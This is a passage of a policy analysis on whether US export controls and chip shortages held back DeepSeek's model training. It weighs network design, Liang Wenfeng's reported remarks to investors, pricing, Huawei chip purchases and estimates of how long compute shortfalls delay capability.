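If DeepSeek had rented the same chips abroad under this rule, the data centre would have needed a licence for V3's training but not for R1's. About 300 GB200 chips would reach the limit, far fewer than the estimate for V4-Pro. The rule would therefore cover a large model's main training run, but a company could still do a good deal of later training and experimentation below the limit.

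It also leaves at least one way to use large clusters. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

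## Testing whether a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back

A shortage of chips held DeepSeek back if having more would have changed what it did, for example by letting it train a larger model, run more experiments or release V4 sooner. Having few chips isn't enough to show this, because DeepSeek might have trained the same models and served the same users with twice as many. The effect of a shortage can also differ between activities, because a company may have enough chips to serve its users but too few to run all the experiments it wants.

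Even if a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back, the export controls caused it only if DeepSeek wanted more chips at the price companies elsewhere paid and the rules kept it from getting them. DeepSeek might instead have bought few chips because they were expensive, or because Nvidia couldn't make enough to meet demand.

### The network built for 16,384 chips

DeepSeek's most direct statement on the subject is that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept V3's cluster far below the 16,384 chips its network could have connected. DeepSeek used switches with 64 ports (Zhao et al.). In a two-layer network, each lower switch uses half its ports for the upper layer and the other 32 for chips, so 64 lower switches can connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. DeepSeek built eight such networks side by side, one for each chip in a server, which gives 8 × 2,048 = 16,384. This is the design's maximum capacity,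 and DeepSeek may not have planned to buy that many chips.

The design still suggests that DeepSeek wanted room to add more chips. A single two-layer network would have been just big enough for 2,048 chips, at about the same cost per connection, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate. But separate networks have other benefits, such as keeping congestion in one from slowing the others.

A full network of 16,384 H800s running for the same 54 days would have given DeepSeek 21.3 million GPU-hours, eight times what V3's pre-training used and about two-thirds of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

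The statement covers only one cluster and leaves out DeepSeek's A100s and any other chips. Zhao and colleagues also didn't name the policy they meant, though US export controls are the obvious candidate, since Nvidia could sell the H800 in China for only about eight months. But the statement is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s, because the network could have connected all of them. Either DeepSeek kept the others elsewhere or the estimate is too high.

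Cost also limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance with Google, xAI and Meta as having clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The two Chinese companies faced the same American rules as DeepSeek, so the rules alone can't explain why DeepSeek's cluster was so much smaller.

### Liang's remarks in 2024

Liang said in a July 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. ChinaTalk translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. His remark is good evidence that he wanted more chips than he could get, although he didn't say how many or what he would have done with them.

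Other answers in the interview suggest a milder shortage. Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval, which would be hard to allow if every chip were in use. He also said that more investment doesn't necessarily produce more innovation. These answers are compatible with his first remark if DeepSeek had enough chips for small experiments but too few for a much larger model.

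CSIS cites a second figure from Liang, that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. It takes this to be the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. The translated interview contains the same numbers with a different meaning. Liang was comparing the best Chinese methods with the best international ones:

- weaker model designs and training methods: 2 times the computing
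- less efficient use of data: another 2 times
- together: 2 × 2 = 4 times

Liang didn't mention the H800 or export controls in that answer. CSIS may have meant another interview, but the numbers match, so it more likely misread this one. A penalty of that size is also implausible for the H800, because the penalty from its slower links was at most about 8% for V3. If Liang was right about Chinese methods, they made any shortage worse, because a company that needs four times the computing for the same result runs out of chips sooner.

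### What Liang told investors in 2026

Liang was blunter in May 2026, if the leaked minutes of an investor meeting are accurate. Zhang Yushuo noted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. But 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for their content. Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The minutes are therefore probably genuine, though the circulating text contains obvious transcription errors.

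According to Zhang Yushuo, Liang told the investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. That would mean DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before then, which supports the lower half of the estimated range for early 2025.

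The minutes describe what looks very much like a binding limit on how many chips DeepSeek could buy. Liang said he would gladly spend all of DeepSeek's new money on chips, and pay a premium for them, but couldn't find enough at a reasonable price. DeepSeek was raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and he said its purchasing team would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion of that on chips during the year.

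Liang also said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, while China's have tens of billions. The 800 billion must be an estimate, because the leading American companies don't publish this number. If DeepSeek trained a model that size as efficiently as V3 and on the same amount of text, it would need:

- 800 billion ÷ 37 billion = 21.6 times as much computing
- 21.6 × 2.664 million = 57.6 million GPU-hours
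- 57.6 million ÷ 20,000 chips = 2,880 hours, or 120 days

DeepSeek could therefore have trained such a model in about four months, but only by stopping all its other work. Liang similarly said that DeepSeek could force through the training of a model that large but couldn't do enough research beforehand. On his account, the shortage mainly limited DeepSeek's experiments, which in turn limited how large a model it could sensibly attempt. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

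One of his claims looks exaggerated. According to Zhang Yushuo, he said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train an 800-billion-parameter model even with all the new funding. In the minutes, he says training would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. These would cost $3.5 billion, about half the new funding, at the $70,000 per Blackwell that Unemployment Labs assumed. His claim could be true only if the chips cost far more in China or if the total includes the cost of research.

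Liang also had reasons to emphasise chips, since he was speaking to investors whose money would pay for them, and blaming hardware is kinder to his staff than blaming their work. Even so, he didn't attribute every difference to computing. He told the investors that American companies had an earlier start on high-quality training data labelled by experts, and that the main obstacle to catching up was time rather than money or chips.

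The decision to raise money also changes how to read his 2024 remark. If DeepSeek can get more chips by paying more, the controls work partly like a price increase and less like a fixed ration, and money had become part of the problem by 2026.

### Sign-ups, prices and release dates

DeepSeek's actions are a useful check on Liang's statements. In early 2025, its service had widespread outages, and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is far more likely. Both explanations could be true, because an attack does more damage to a service with no spare capacity.

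Even if a lack of capacity was the whole problem, the export controls may not have caused it. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within a week of R1's release, and no company can install thousands of chips that quickly. CSIS itself notes that OpenAI, which could buy any chip it wanted, had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it was short of GPUs. DeepSeek may also have preferred to keep its chips for research. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang has little interest in consumers and said DeepSeek had once considered closing its consumer products.

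Prices should show a shortage more clearly, because a company that can't serve everyone has good reason to charge more. In 2024 DeepSeek instead offered V2 for 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said this still left a small profit. DeepSeek is unlikely to have started a price war if it was desperately short of serving capacity.

V4 is a better example of a shortage. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports from the minutes that DeepSeek first set a high price because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter. The chips that arrived that spring may have made the cut possible, or the feared demand may never have appeared. By May, serving users was no longer the main constraint. According to 李 and 温, Liang said that raising the price by half, or even doubling it, would barely reduce usage, and that lowering it would attract little more.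 DeepSeek kept the lower price anyway, which a company with too few servers would not have done.

Release dates are the weakest of these signs. DeepSeek took seven months to go from V2 to V3 and 16 months from V3 to V4. *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, an opinion article by Yang, says that export rules and supply limits slowed R2, the planned successor to R1, and that Beijing's pressure to use Huawei's chips added to the delay. That explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek also released R1 and updates to V3 during those 16 months, and larger models can run late for many reasons unrelated to chips.

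### The move to Huawei chips

According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Two separate comparisons give a similar idea of what they are worth:

- Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100: 16,000 × 0.5 = 8,000 H100-equivalents
- Liang said four of them match one Blackwell: 16,000 ÷ 4 × 2.5 = 10,000 H100-equivalents

The allocation would therefore add 40% to 50% to the computing DeepSeek had in May 2026. A company free to buy Nvidia's chips would have little technical reason to choose a chip so much weaker. In the minutes, Liang said that Chinese chips would have struggled to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, and that companies turned to them because they had no choice.

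For DeepSeek, though, the purchase is only moderate evidence of a shortage. Liang told investors that its main purpose was to help Huawei develop the software and tools around its chips. He added that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, this is the closest Liang has come to admitting that DeepSeek used restricted hardware, and it fits the Blackwell pattern in V4's weights. It also means the controls limited DeepSeek less than they limited larger Chinese companies, which have more to lose from breaking American rules.

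### When both sides use the same method

None of this can directly show what DeepSeek would have done with unrestricted access. Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks this is the comparison that matters, and that without the controls China might already have been ahead of the United States in AI. His reasons are that leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, and that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly as many highly cited papers. That makes his scenario possible, but spending before 2022 can't establish how the next three years would have gone.

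Amodei makes a narrower argument, which is easier to test, that a more efficient method doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips, because competitors can adopt the method too. Suppose one company has 10,000 chips, another has 100,000, and a new method halves the computing needed for any given result. The table measures work in chip-months, where one chip-month is the work one chip does in a month with the old method.

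| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest three-month training run, old method | 30,000 chip-months | 300,000 chip-months |
| Largest three-month training run, new method | Worth 60,000 | Worth 600,000 |
| Time to train a model that needed 100,000 chip-months, old method | 10 months | 1 month |
| Time to train the same model, new method | 5 months | Half a month |

If both companies become equally more efficient, the one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much training. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. On that curve, doubling efficiency adds about 6 percentage points for both companies, and the larger one stays 20 points ahead.

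The argument holds only if the larger company does not already have the method. If it does, only the smaller company gains, and its disadvantage in effective computing power falls from twentyfold to tenfold. According to CSIS, where V3 used techniques that American companies had already discovered privately, DeepSeek was catching up.

The last two rows of the table show the main objection to Amodei. The new method cuts the smaller company's wait for that particular model from ten months to five, but leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is what matters to someone who cares about which country has the best model, while someone who worries about China reaching a specific dangerous capability will look at the date, which is now five months earlier. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* accepts both points: better methods let more organisations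 train powerful models, and they also feed into the next, larger generation.

### How long a shortage delays a model

The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so a company with too few chips can often reach that level by waiting. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, writing for RAND, report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months over 12 years, a 262,000-fold reduction. Chip performance per dollar also doubled every two years. Together, the two trends halve the cost about every six months, or fourfold each year. In one of Lin and Heim's examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

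These rates can be used to convert a chip shortage into a delay. The table uses both Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold annual improvement in algorithms and the fourfold rate.

| Shortfall in computing | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 4 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 20 months |
| 20 times | 33 months | 26 months |

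The slower rate is probably the better guide for a company under export controls, because part of the faster rate comes from new chips that the company may not be able to buy.

On this view, the controls delay a capability but don't prevent it, and each tenfold increase in the shortfall adds only about two years. Liang seems to see it similarly. He told investors that a stable team was the one thing DeepSeek couldn't do without, and that other problems might delay it by about a year but wouldn't stop it.

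A delay still benefits the country that is ahead, especially if it can use its lead to extend it. Amodei thinks this could happen once AI systems help to build better ones. The case for controls is much weaker if the leader gains little from being first. Brookings argues that the controls may even be speeding up China's progress. That is unlikely, because the efficiency gains caused by the controls would have to outweigh the computing power they took away, and little of V3's efficiency can be traced to the controls.

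### Comparing the expected delay with DeepSeek's lag

Estimates of how far DeepSeek trails the best American models vary. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Liang put the lag at 12 to 18 months in the 2026 minutes. Huxiu's article from the same year put Chinese models in general only six to eight months behind. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, and Liang was explaining to investors why he needed chips, so both had reasons to describe a large gap. The three estimates also measure different things, so they can't show whether the lag was growing.

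At the rates in the table, Amodei's seven to ten months corresponds to a roughly two- to threefold shortfall in computing, and Liang's 12 to 18 months to a three- to eightfold shortfall. A shortage of chips could easily account for gaps of this size, but so could later access to good training data or a later start.

Liang also claimed that DeepSeek achieved its results with about a twentieth of the computing American companies used. By the usual trend, a company with a twentieth of the computing should be 26 to 33 months behind. If his estimate of a 12-to-18-month lag is right, DeepSeek did considerably better than the trend. But elsewhere in the minutes he rounds the lag to two years. Over two years, the trend alone would cut the computing needed by a factor of 9 to 16, so DeepSeek's methods would account for much less of the saving.

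The comparison does not work at all for whole chip fleets. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025 was 50 to 125 times the 20,000 chips that Liang described. A shortfall that large would imply that DeepSeek lags by roughly three to four years, far more than anyone reports. Google DeepMind doesn't put all its chips into one model, and DeepSeek can learn from published research and the outputs of American models without running the experiments behind them.

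A large shortage of chips can therefore exist alongside a small gap in model quality. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. He considered that lead more important than benchmark scores at any one moment, because a country with more chips can use AI on a much larger scale. If he is right, model rankings are a poor measure of the effects of export controls.

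### When the controls take effect

Amodei supported the controls but didn't think they had held DeepSeek back much by January 2025. He wrote that the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". He based this on the 50,000 Hoppers reported by SemiAnalysis, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. But counted in H100-equivalents, the fleet is about half as large, which would make it a sixth to a quarter the size of its American rivals' fleets. The gap would be wider if SemiAnalysis counted too many chips.

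More broadly, he argued that the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He thought the controls would matter when the best models needed millions of chips, because smugglers can hide $1 billion in trade but not $100 billion. Allen similarly expected the controls to have their greatest effects with later generations of chips.

Lin and Heim give a simpler reason for the delay. Export controls restrict new purchases and leave existing chips running, so they "need time to take effect". DeepSeek's A100s and H800s both predated the October 2023 rule. Lin and Heim argue that if the US government had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at arithmetic. At the same utilisation, V3's pre-training would then have taken:

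- on 2,048 H20s: 54 days × 6.7 = about a year
- in the same 54 days: 2,048 × 6.7 = about 13,700 H20s

DeepSeek might have managed either, but with far less computing power left for experiments. This is the clearest way that V3 came too early to test the controls as they have stood since 2023.

How long a shortage lasts after that depends mostly on China's own chipmakers. Liang expected Huawei's production to remain a bottleneck for about three years but doubted that it would still be one after five. Epoch AI is much less optimistic. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese factories to make enough of it for Huawei to catch up by 2030.
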